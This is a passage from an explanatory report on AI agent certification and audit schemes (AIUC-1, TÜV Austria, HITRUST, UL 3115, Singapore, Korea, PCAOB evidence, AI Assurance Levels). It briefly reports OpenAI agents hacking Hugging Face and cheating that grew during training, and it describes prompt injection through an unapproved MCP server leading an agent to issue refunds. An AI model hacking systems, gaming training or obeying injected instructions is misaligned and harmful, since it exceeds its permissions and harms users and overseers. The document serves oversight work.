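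AIUC itself expects buyers to add their own checks to a vendor's assurance. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reach a documented conclusion about each material or high-risk deployment. The deployment's owner would first set out its purpose, boundaries, controls, tests and remaining risk, and an independent team would then validate this. The same advice applies to the shop on a smaller scale, so someone there should compare the certificate's scope with the agent as the shop has set it up.

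### A standard that changes every quarter

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Sensiba says the revisions respond to new AI capabilities, new research and real incidents. By the end of 2027, when the AICPA's proposed SOC 2 criteria would become compulsory, AIUC should have revised its standard four or five more times.

According to AI Era, the first revision of AIUC-1 in 2026 changed 26 requirements. That is more than half the standard if these requirements are the same units as the 49 controls LatticeFlow counts. Mindgard reports that the revision also added controls for voice agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first voice company to be certified and is also a technical contributor to the standard.

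The second revision of 2026 dealt with how agents connect to tools. Many agents now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that lets a model use outside software without custom code for each connection. The program that offers a tool in this format is called an MCP server. Anyone can write one, which is convenient for developers and attackers alike. MCP Shield, a website about the security of these connections, summarises the main changes:

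- Agents should connect only to MCP servers that the organisation has approved, and the organisation should contain these programs while they run, so that a compromised one can't reach everything else.
- Callers must prove who they are, and traffic must be encrypted, across MCP, direct connections to models and a protocol that agents use to talk to each other.
- The system should check whether the agent is allowed to make each tool call, validate what goes in and comes out, and log it.

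If an employee at the refund vendor connects the agent to a free parcel-tracking server found online, the server's replies could contain hidden instructions to refund an order. Under the revised standard, the vendor should block the connection because nobody has approved the server. If the connection is made anyway, a check on the refund call could stop the payment by comparing it with the warehouse's record of returned goods, and investigators would be able to trace the instruction to its source in the log.

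An auditor can verify most of these controls from settings and records, so the revision strengthened the audit at least as much as the testing.

Coding agents show why the list has to keep growing. KPMG names Cursor and Lovable, whose tools write software, among the certificate holders. A coding agent may delete files, install a package from an unknown author or copy a password into code it publishes. Rules written for customer service, such as a cap on payments, don't address these risks.

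Frequent revision is a drawback for buyers because two current certificates may rest on different requirements. The new rules on tool connections, for example, came after a certificate from February 2026 but before one from November. AI Era's wiki accounts for this in its scale for rating companies' AI security, which places certification against the most recent quarterly version one level above being ready for an assessment. The shop should ask which version the auditor used, and whether the vendor has to meet new requirements at once or only at renewal.

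### Who tests, who certifies and who approves the auditors

Public descriptions of AIUC-1 differ on who does what. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced that its certification came "from" AIUC and was "conducted by Schellman". BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* presents certification as a BSI service that combines adversarial testing with a structured audit. A buyer could reasonably conclude that any of AIUC, Schellman or BSI issues certificates.

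Sensiba, which performs the audits, gives the clearest account. It says the auditor issues the report and AIUC issues the certificate. Zeltser also names AIUC as the issuer, and Fieldguide's wording is consistent with this division. The phrase "Conducted by Schellman" would then refer to the audit. In ISO/IEC terms, AIUC is both scheme owner and certifier, and firms such as Schellman, Sensiba and BSI are its auditors. According to Zeltser, the vendor chooses among these firms.

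It is less clear who runs the technical tests. Zeltser says AIUC does, while D004 calls for the vendor to appoint expert third parties, which could mean AIUC, the auditor or a specialist laboratory. Both accounts can be right if vendors normally appoint AIUC, which seems the most likely arrangement. AIUC would then be testing vendors' agents in addition to writing the standard, helping vendors prepare, issuing the certificates and having an insurance business that depends on the risk. This concentration of roles has drawn criticism.

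Auditors described as "accredited" for AIUC-1 most likely get that status from AIUC, since a scheme owner commonly decides which auditors may work under its scheme. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, and used "authorized" for the same status in the text below the headline. Sensiba (2026) moved from provisional to full accreditation in November. LRQA, another assurance firm, has announced a partnership with AIUC-1 that offers businesses a pilot. Readers who know ISO certification may confuse the AIUC-1 status with accreditation by a body such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which accredited Sensiba in May 2025, but for ISO/IEC 42001. "Authorized" would be the better word for the AIUC-1 status. The status is useful as a sign that AIUC is satisfied with the auditor, but it isn't an independent body's finding that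 the auditor is competent and impartial.

Zeltser expects a new certification to take several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers learn to ask better questions. AIUC-1 is still early in that process. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm to be certified, Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". These firsts suggest that a shop comparing five refund agents may find only one or two with a certificate, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence against the others.

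### The joint offering with the AICPA

The certification that the AICPA and AIUC launched in October 2026 combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other, since a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers how controls operated and AIUC-1 adds how the agent behaved under test. Some firms, including Sensiba, already do both kinds of work, so a vendor may be able to gather evidence such as access records once and use it for both.

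The partners themselves describe the offering as the "first", and a vendor could already obtain a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate separately. The offering's main contribution may be to introduce AIUC-1 to accountants and their clients, who know SOC 2 but may never have heard of AIUC.

The shop would still have to check that the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate cover the same system. A SOC 2 report often covers a company's whole platform over several months, while an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, which testers examine at intervals. If the vendor switched to a new underlying model on 1 July, a SOC 2 report for January to June would describe controls around the old model, and tests from August would show how the new one behaved. Neither would show whether the vendor handled the switch properly, so the shop would need to ask for the record of who approved it.

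## Which other schemes test the system as well as the paperwork?

AIUC-1's testers try to make an agent fail. TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, measures how often an AI system gets the right answer in one defined use and checks whether that is often enough. Four other programmes (two American, one Singaporean and one South Korean) also involve technical testing, but it is harder to tell whether an outsider measures how the system behaves.

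### TÜV Austria's audit catalogue

TÜV Austria began work on its catalogue in 2019 with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduced the first version, which has separate parts for the requirements and the instructions for auditors. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy, and "functional requirements" concerning the data, the model and its performance.

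The central idea is *functional trustworthiness*, meaning evidence that a system does its intended job well enough under the conditions in which people will use it. It requires a statistical definition of the intended use (the *application domain*), minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test on independently drawn samples. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), an earlier paper from the same collaboration, described TÜV Austria's certificate as the only one then on the market that covered the final product's quality as well as the development process.

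### Defining the use

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Theirs labels painted metal parts in photographs as intact or faulty, depending on whether the paint is scratched.

The definition of the classifier's application domain begins with the intended use and operating conditions, for example parts from one type of machine in factories across Austria. It then lists the technical requirements for the inputs, such as the sizes and colours of the parts and the resolution of the photographs. A factory manager could use these two descriptions to decide whether the classifier suits the factory. The definition ends with a procedure for drawing test samples, detailed enough for a third party to repeat the evaluation.

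How testers choose the parts can change the result a great deal. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the classifier gets every blue part right and every red part wrong. If testers pick parts at random from production, it scores about 80%. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, it scores 50%. Both figures are correct, but the first predicts the classifier's accuracy in normal production, while the second gives more weight to its errors on red parts. A buyer who sees only "80% accurate" can't tell that the classifier would get every part wrong in a factory that paints everything red.

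The definition is a text, so people may disagree about what it covers, such as whether "daylight" includes a dark afternoon in December. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow an idea from product liability law, where an average consumer's expectations help to decide whether product information is adequate. They take the true domain to be what reasonably informed users, on average, would understand the text to mean. This seems workable, but the statistics then depend on a human judgement about which parts belong in the sample.

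### Setting the minimum

The developer should set minimum performance requirements before or early in development, based on the business case, the law and an assessment of the risks. For example, a system that checks for scratches should meet a higher minimum on parts that have to resist corrosion, where a missed scratch might lead to an accident, than on garden chairs, where it might lead to one complaint.

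The choice of metric matters as much as the minimum score. If 20 parts in 1,000 are scratched, a classifier that labels every part intact is 98% accurate but finds none of the scratched ones. The developer therefore also needs a minimum for *recall*, the share of scratched parts that the classifier catches, and probably one for *precision*, the share of flagged parts that are actually scratched. TÜV Austria's auditors have met developers who looked only at accuracy.

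The catalogue also allows minimums for fairness and resistance to attack. Some requirements, such as whether a person can intervene in time, can't be expressed as a number, so auditors have to assess them qualitatively.

The developer has much influence over the pass mark, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but TÜV Austria also expects a statistical test to confirm that the system exceeds it.

### Testing on new data

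Testers follow the recipe to draw samples that were not in the model's training data. The development team shouldn't be able to inspect these samples, since engineers who know the test can tune the system to it.

To pass, a classifier must score far enough above the minimum that luck is an unlikely explanation. In one worked example, the minimum accuracy is 90% and the classifier scores 94%. A classifier whose true accuracy was only 90% would score at least that well by luck about 12% of the time on a test of 100 parts, but only about 3% of the time on a test of 200. Schweighofer and colleagues apply the conventional limit of 5%, so the classifier passes with 200 parts but not with 100. The burden of proof is on the developer, whose classifier may be good enough and still not pass because the test set was too small.

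The test result holds only for the exact model that the testers examined. Retraining the model voids the result. A developer who kept retraining and retesting would eventually pass by luck, so repeated tests need a statistical correction.

### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from several years of certification audits but do not report how often each one occurred.

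Several of the mistakes cause *data leakage*, in which a model's test results look too good because it got information during development that it won't have in real use. Some developers had split images from one video sequence between the training and test data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the model was tested on images much like those it had trained on. Others had processed the whole dataset before splitting it, for example by rescaling every value using an average that included the test data.

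Experts can easily miss overlap between training and test data, as a well-known case from outside the audits shows. Researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, and the model could recognise features of a patient instead of signs of the disease. When the researchers later separated the patients, performance fell.

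Auditors also found badly defined domains. One kind of system had training and test data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although its developer meant to sell it across Europe. Some developers had simulated difficult operating conditions by putting filters over ordinary images, so they had never trained or tested the model on the real conditions. Others left out technical details of how they recorded the data. A test of the scratch detector, for example, might then not show how well it works in a factory whose camera hangs at a different angle.

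Other findings were more basic. Test sets were too small, and developers ignored systematic failures on unusual cases because the overall score looked good. In some projects, a few simple rules from an expert would have been enough, without machine learning.

An auditor could not detect most of these problems from a test score alone, and leakage improves the score. The auditor needs records and interviews to find out where the data came from and when the developer split it. Schweighofer and colleagues call it "an illusion" to think that performance tests alone are sufficient.

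### From audit to certificate

TÜV AUSTRIA first goes through the catalogue's requirements, then audits documents and interviews staff, and finally carries out a technical inspection of the machine-learning work and its protection against manipulation. TÜV AUSTRIA estimates on its Turkish site that the process takes three to four months. The inspection covers test reports, which suggests that developers run at least some of the tests and inspectors check them. The sampling recipe would let inspectors repeat the tests on new data.

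The certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year. The developer has to monitor the system in use, but the published procedure does not schedule repeat performance tests. The scheme therefore falls short of combined certification on repeat testing, and is less strict than AIUC-1, which has quarterly tests.

TÜV Austria currently certifies only *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. The refund agent wouldn't qualify, though a small classifier inside it that separates refund requests from other emails might.

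TÜV Austria's scheme isn't accredited, and its certificate doesn't count as a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act. TÜV Austria provides the actual requirements only on request. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes the company's 2021 paper as a summary of the framework and a reference point.

### Measuring a rate or searching for failures

TÜV Austria's method works well when testers can sample from a stable population of inputs and know the right answer for each one. Metal parts from one type of machine come close to meeting these conditions, because a tester can draw 200 of them and have a person check each for scratches.

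For the refund agent, a tester could draw 1,000 of last month's emails at random and ask the shop's staff to grade the agent's decisions. This would give a decent estimate of the error rate in ordinary use. But perhaps none of those emails came from an attacker, and nobody can specify how to sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

Red teaming, AIUC-1's approach, suits that problem better because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists. But it gives a poor estimate of how often the agent will fail in use, because the tester chose emails that seemed likely to succeed. If no attack succeeds, the agent may be robust, or the tester may not have thought of an attack that would work.

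The right choice depends on what worries the buyer. A factory that wants to know how many scratched parts will reach its customers needs a measured failure rate. A shop that lets strangers' emails reach its payment system needs someone to search for failures, and would also benefit from a failure rate for ordinary requests.

The Austrian catalogue requires the developer to assess how someone might attack the system, consider possible defences, and measure its robustness using current attack methods. For an image classifier, an attack program searches for the change to the image that most increases the model's error, while keeping the change below a fixed size, often around 8/255 of the brightness range. Such a change is hard for a person to notice but may still flip the label from faulty to intact. There is no equally good measure of the size of a change to an email, because changing one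 word can turn a question into an instruction.

The catalogue also requires developers to describe abnormal situations, collect test data for each and measure whether the system detects them. This turns part of an open-ended problem into several narrow ones, but it only helps with situations described in advance. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of models without a specific intended use to future work.

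### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, treats testing mainly as one more control. It offers an AI certificate as an addition to its general security assessments. HITRUST (2024) calls the addition *ai1* when it accompanies either of the two lighter assessments, e1 or i1, and *ai2* with the two-year r2 assessment. The certificate is available for generative AI, predictive models and older rule-based systems that are already in use. The assessment applies up to 44 AI security requirements to the model, the platform it runs on and any specialised computing equipment.

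HITRUST's requirements include security evaluations such as red teaming. Under a related requirement on threat modelling, the organisation itself must identify the threats its AI system faces and the countermeasures it has. The organisation presumably also has to do or commission the red teaming. An external assessor then examines the controls and submits the assessment to HITRUST.

According to HITRUST (2024), an r2 assessment with ai2 passes only if every domain averages at least 62, with the AI requirements included. The score reflects how mature the controls are, not the percentage of attacks the system blocked. Because it is an average, strong controls can make up for weak ones. Under this rule alone, a domain with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 0 would pass with 67.5, even if the 0 was for red teaming.

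An r2 certificate lasts two years, subject to conditions that HITRUST set out in a letter to IBM. The organisation must complete an interim assessment, have no data breach that the law requires it to report, and make no significant change that might affect its ability to meet the criteria. If it fails to meet any condition, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate. A condition about significant changes is useful for AI, but somebody has to decide whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

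The certificate covers only security. HITRUST notes that it doesn't address the parts of the EU AI Act on fundamental rights, safety and ethics. A shop could learn something from the certificate about the refund vendor's defences against prompt injection, but little about whether the agent invents refund terms.

### UL Solutions

UL Solutions, a US company best known for testing electrical products, certifies products that contain AI under UL 3115, a set of requirements published on 31 October 2025. Products shown to meet these requirements by "testing and assessment" may carry the UL Mark, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March, for the Qcells Energy Management System and the Omniconn Platform 4.0.

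In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, explains that it currently delivers the service "entirely through document review". Customers send in documents about how they built their systems. A buyer would probably assume that UL had tested these products. Later in the interview, however, Slone says that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". This seems most likely to mean that UL reviews records of tests that its customers ran.

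UL 3115 may still lead to a testing scheme. UL Solutions describes it as a way to evaluate how AI systems behave in real operating conditions, and the company can update it quickly because it isn't yet a full standard. For now, UL's certificate belongs with the document-based frameworks. Slone says the certificate covers one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time, with surveillance and recertification to follow.

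### Singapore's pilot and its accreditation of testers

In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

Much existing work tested foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath such applications. The foundation wanted tests of whole applications, because connecting a model to a company's data and software creates more places where something can go wrong. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, one finding was that testing still needs human experts at every stage, from designing tests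 to interpreting results.

The pilot did not issue certificates. It led to voluntary testing guidelines and, in July 2025, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still matches companies with testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI systems, due to open by the third quarter of the year. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) explains that companies had trouble finding capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified one. Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical testing against published guidelines, along with its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

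As with other accreditation, the finding applies to the testing firm, not to any agent it tests. The foundation also warns that a firm's assessment won't cover later updates, differences between deployments or risks from connecting the system to other companies' software.

### South Korea's certification of AI trustworthiness

South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) runs a voluntary scheme called Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). In July 2026 it certified a 32-billion-parameter language model from the telecoms company KT (Yun, 2026, *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*).

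In its announcement, KT described this as the first time in Korea that a model series had passed "continuous verification". An earlier model in the series already had a certificate, so two different models passed one assessment each. Assessing successive models is good practice, but it isn't the same as retesting one system while its certificate is valid.

KT also cited a result of about 87% on a benchmark, separate from the certificate, that measures how well a model completes tasks using outside software. The model failed roughly one task in eight. Yun gives no results from TTA's own assessment, no pass mark and no period of validity, so the certificate is hard to compare with the others. The certificate also covers only the model, so a shop whose refund agent ran on KT's model would still need to have the agent tested.

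A CAT certificate can also cover how an organisation governs AI. In May 2026 TTA awarded one to the Gyeonggi provincial government. According to DigitalToday, the reviewers looked at decision-making, data use, organisational culture, compliance and risk management. A buyer who sees "CAT certified" therefore has to find out whether TTA assessed a model or an organisation's governance.

TTA offers technical testing separately. Since July 2025 it has tested the security of AI models and issued reports of the results, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025). Such a report could tell a buyer more than the certificate does. 홍 (2026) reports in *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* that in August 2026 TTA also launched a certification for AI in manufacturing, which runs from building the dataset to operating the system. Limiting the certification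 to one industry should make it easier to define the system's use and set meaningful minimums, as TÜV Austria does.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it certifies | Who tests, and on whose data | Pass criterion | Validity | Do tests recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Austria | One supervised-learning application in a defined use | Developer's tests, checked by inspectors; independent samples from the defined use | Performance significantly above risk-based minimums | 3 years | Annual audit; no scheduled repeat of performance tests |
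| HITRUST ai2 | Security of a deployed AI system | Organisation arranges its own security tests; external assessor examines controls | Average score of at least 62 in every domain | 2 years, with conditions | Interim assessment of controls |
| UL 3115 | One version of a product for one use | UL reviews the customer's documents | Meets the UL 3115 requirements | One point in time, then recertification | Surveillance, currently through documents |
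| Singapore's tester accreditation | A testing firm, not an AI system | Assessors check the firm's testing work | Technical competence and business criteria | 12 months | Firm must renew; no retests of AI systems |
| South Korea's CAT | A model or an organisation's AI governance | TTA assesses; source of test data not public for KT's model | Not public for KT's model | Not public for KT's model | New assessment for KT's next model |
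| AIUC-1 | One AI agent or product | Third parties, using attacks and scenarios they devise | No maximum failure rate in the tool-call requirement | 12 months | At least every 3 months |

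## What can the audit establish?

Most of these schemes have someone examine the company's controls. The examination might be a phone call or a week of reading source code, and a buyer can rarely tell which from the certificate.

### Four ways to check the refund limit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines the procedures auditors use. Four of them can be used to check the refund agent's $100 limit, and they run roughly from weakest to strongest.

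*Inquiry* means asking a company's staff. The auditor asks an engineer at the vendor whether refunds above $100 need approval, and the engineer says yes. The engineer may be right, or may be remembering how things worked last year. Under the PCAOB standard, inquiry alone is never enough to support a conclusion that a control works. It is still worth doing, because the auditor can learn where to look next from an answer such as "yes, except for two shops on our old payment connector".

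*Inspection* means examining records or settings. The auditor might open the settings page and see that the limit is $100, or look for a named approver on past refunds. Originals are more reliable than copies, so a screenshot that the vendor emails is weaker evidence than what the auditor sees on the live page.

*Observation* means watching someone else operate the control. For example, the auditor sits with a supervisor as a $140 request comes in for approval. This shows only what happened during the visit, and being watched may change what people do. A supervisor who normally clicks "approve all" will probably read each request while an auditor is watching.

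*Reperformance* means that the auditor carries out the control independently. To test the limit, the auditor could submit refunds of $99, $100 and $101 and check that the software holds only the $101 refund. To test the supervisor's approvals, the auditor could decide 30 old requests under the refund policy and compare the results with the supervisor's decisions. This comparison shows whether the approvals were correct, which the records don't show.

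This order follows from PCAOB's general rule that evidence an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, although PCAOB doesn't rank the procedures in exactly this way. The rule has exceptions. For example, one morning's observation may be weaker evidence than six months of trustworthy logs. More evidence also doesn't make up for poor quality. Ten engineers may all say the limit is on because they read the same memo.

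The auditor also has to choose which refunds to examine. Suppose staff approved 400 refunds above $100 in six months. A program could check all 400, or the auditor could pick the 20 largest, which cover much of the money. But the PCAOB doesn't let auditors project results from hand-picked items to the rest. Any selection also depends on a complete list. If the vendor exports only refunds marked "approved", the list will omit any that weren't. The auditor should therefore first compare the export's total with the payment ledger.

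Redoing a company's calculations can also reveal mistakes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing response as negative. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small, which also made the miscounted response matter more.

### Design, operation and assurance

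The auditor judges a control's design by asking whether the control would do its job if it worked exactly as described. A limit on each payment fails this test, because the agent can split a claim into several payments that each fall under the limit.

Only the second type of SOC 2 report covers whether a well-designed control also *operated over a period*. One blocked $101 refund on 30 June is decent evidence for the previous six months if the change log shows no edits to the limit. But if the log shows that someone raised the limit to $1,000 for a sale on 12 March and put it back on 19 March, the control failed for that week, even though it blocked the refund in June. One test is not enough to check a supervisor's approvals, so the auditor has to look at requests from across the period, including nights and holidays.

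Accountants also state how much confidence a conclusion should carry. With *limited assurance*, the auditor relies mostly on inquiries and comparisons, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the limit did not operate. With *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence for a positive opinion, for example that the limit operated effectively, in all material respects, from January to June. SOC 2 reports give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

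Readers can easily misread the negative wording, because an auditor who checked very little could truthfully use it. If a certificate doesn't include a level of assurance, the shop should ask which procedures the auditor used on the controls that matter to the shop.

### How access limits the conclusion

With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information or control, such as the system's instructions, its logs or the ability to switch off a filter. *White-box* access covers everything, including source code, training data and the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

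Suppose the auditor asks the agent for a $101 refund and gets a refusal. A black-box auditor can't tell whether the payment software blocked the refund or the model followed its instructions that time. A grey-box auditor can read the log and see whether the agent tried to pay and the software stopped it. A white-box auditor can read the code that blocks refunds, and might notice that it doesn't cover refunds in euros.

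Auditors often have fuller access to some parts of an AI agent than to others. The vendor can show the auditor all its payment software, but may itself have only black-box access to the underlying language model. The auditor can then reach a firm conclusion about the limit and a much weaker one about the model.

Auditors need people who can explain the documents they receive. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. He is surely exaggerating, but an engineer who remembers the sale in March could save the auditor days of searching.

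METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show what deeper access can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. For its review of a different section, on AI that automates AI research, METR also had extensive internal data. Anthropic's public report said its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

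METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

An audit's agreed scope can limit it as much as missing data can. In summer 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI reported on that itself, saying that complex cheating had increased during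 a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, wants outsiders to be able to check such accounts by examining intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and 47 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that develop the most advanced models. The scale links an auditor's access and work to how much confidence the audit's conclusion warrants. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scale became the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage runs.

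| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as stated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, including their written reasoning; some non-public documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; document review; interviews about governance | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; incident information; staff from several departments | Rerunning some of the company's own evaluations; extensive red teaming; matching audited models to deployed ones; comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
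| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; short-notice visits to sites | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification methods themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

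The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would start soon. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. They guessed, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

The levels support different kinds of conclusion. At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They take most of what the company tells them at face value, and their conclusions don't stay valid for long. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules for a particular model. They would have seen the evidence for this themselves.

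AVERI's framework, which is still a proposal, recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

An AIUC-1 certification takes 4 to 10 weeks, so it falls within AAL-1 if judged by duration alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because examining one refund agent takes far less work than examining a whole frontier developer.

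### Has any audit reached the second level?

Probably no audit of this kind has been done in full, although one came close in late 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

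The duration, interviews and internal records fit AAL-2, but the scope does not. METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the speed-up came from AI. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. An AAL-2 audit would also cover safety and security practices more broadly, include extensive red teaming and confirm that the audited models were the deployed ones. METR called its work a "high-access assessment" and did not assign it an assurance level.

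METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its interpretation of evidence they can't see.

AVERI's own pilot, in August 2026, addressed a narrower access problem. Evaluators don't want a developer to see their test questions, in case later models train on them, and developers don't want to hand over their weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. The model processed the prompts inside a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. Both sides had to approve the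 code before it ran.

The seal wasn't complete, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway, so it still had to trust Google to some extent. Nobody published a safety score. An AAL-2 audit could use this technique for its tests, but would also need a great deal of other evidence.

### When a sound finding misleads

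In AVERI's framework, an *abstraction error* is a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company drawn from a sound finding about one part of it.

Suppose the refund vendor gives the auditor a staging copy of its agent, which engineers use to try out changes. The payment software in this copy enforces the $100 limit, so it blocks the auditor's $101 test refund, and the audit report correctly states that the control works. Of the vendor's 30 customers, 28 use the same payment software. The other two still use the old connector, where the limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions, and a persuasive email might get the agent to issue a $500 refund. A reader would therefore be wrong to apply the auditor's finding to all 30 customers.

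AVERI calls this kind of error *configuration drift*. It can also arise after an audit, when someone relaxes a filter or sends evening traffic to a cheaper model. The framework describes three more kinds, which for the refund vendor might look like this:

- *Portfolio blindness.* The auditor examines the refund agent but not an internal support tool that can pay out any amount.
- *Safe parts, unsafe assembly.* One tool changes a customer's bank details and another pays refunds. Each works properly, but an attacker uses the first to redirect a payment from the second.
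- *Boundary mismatch.* The agent resists malicious emails, but anyone with a stolen staff password can raise the limit.

In *Scaling Laws*, Brundage proposes auditing organisations instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). This makes sense for a frontier developer, whose most dangerous system may be unreleased. But for a shop buying one agent, much of an audit of the whole vendor would cover products the shop will never use. The shop needs a narrower audit that covers its own configuration, the tools connected to the agent and the people who can change either.

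### What the audit adds to the tests

A test result applies to the system the testers examined, so someone has to confirm that customers are using the same system. The test report should name the model version, instructions, tools and settings. The auditor can compare these with the vendor's record of releases and with the live system. If the vendor's software requests "the latest version" of the underlying model instead of a named one, the model's owner may have replaced it since the tests without the vendor changing any settings. Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for auditing companies that provide AI models call for evidence that makes past audit results and model changes traceable.

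An audit can also establish whether the vendor records its incidents, provided the auditor starts from a source other than the incident log. Suppose the log lists 12 wrong refunds, and the auditor confirms that staff handled all 12 well. That check can't reveal a thirteenth that nobody logged. To find it, the auditor should start from customer complaints or the shop's stock records and look for each wrong refund in the log. The PCAOB likewise says that a procedure that catches overstatement in accounts may not catch understatement.

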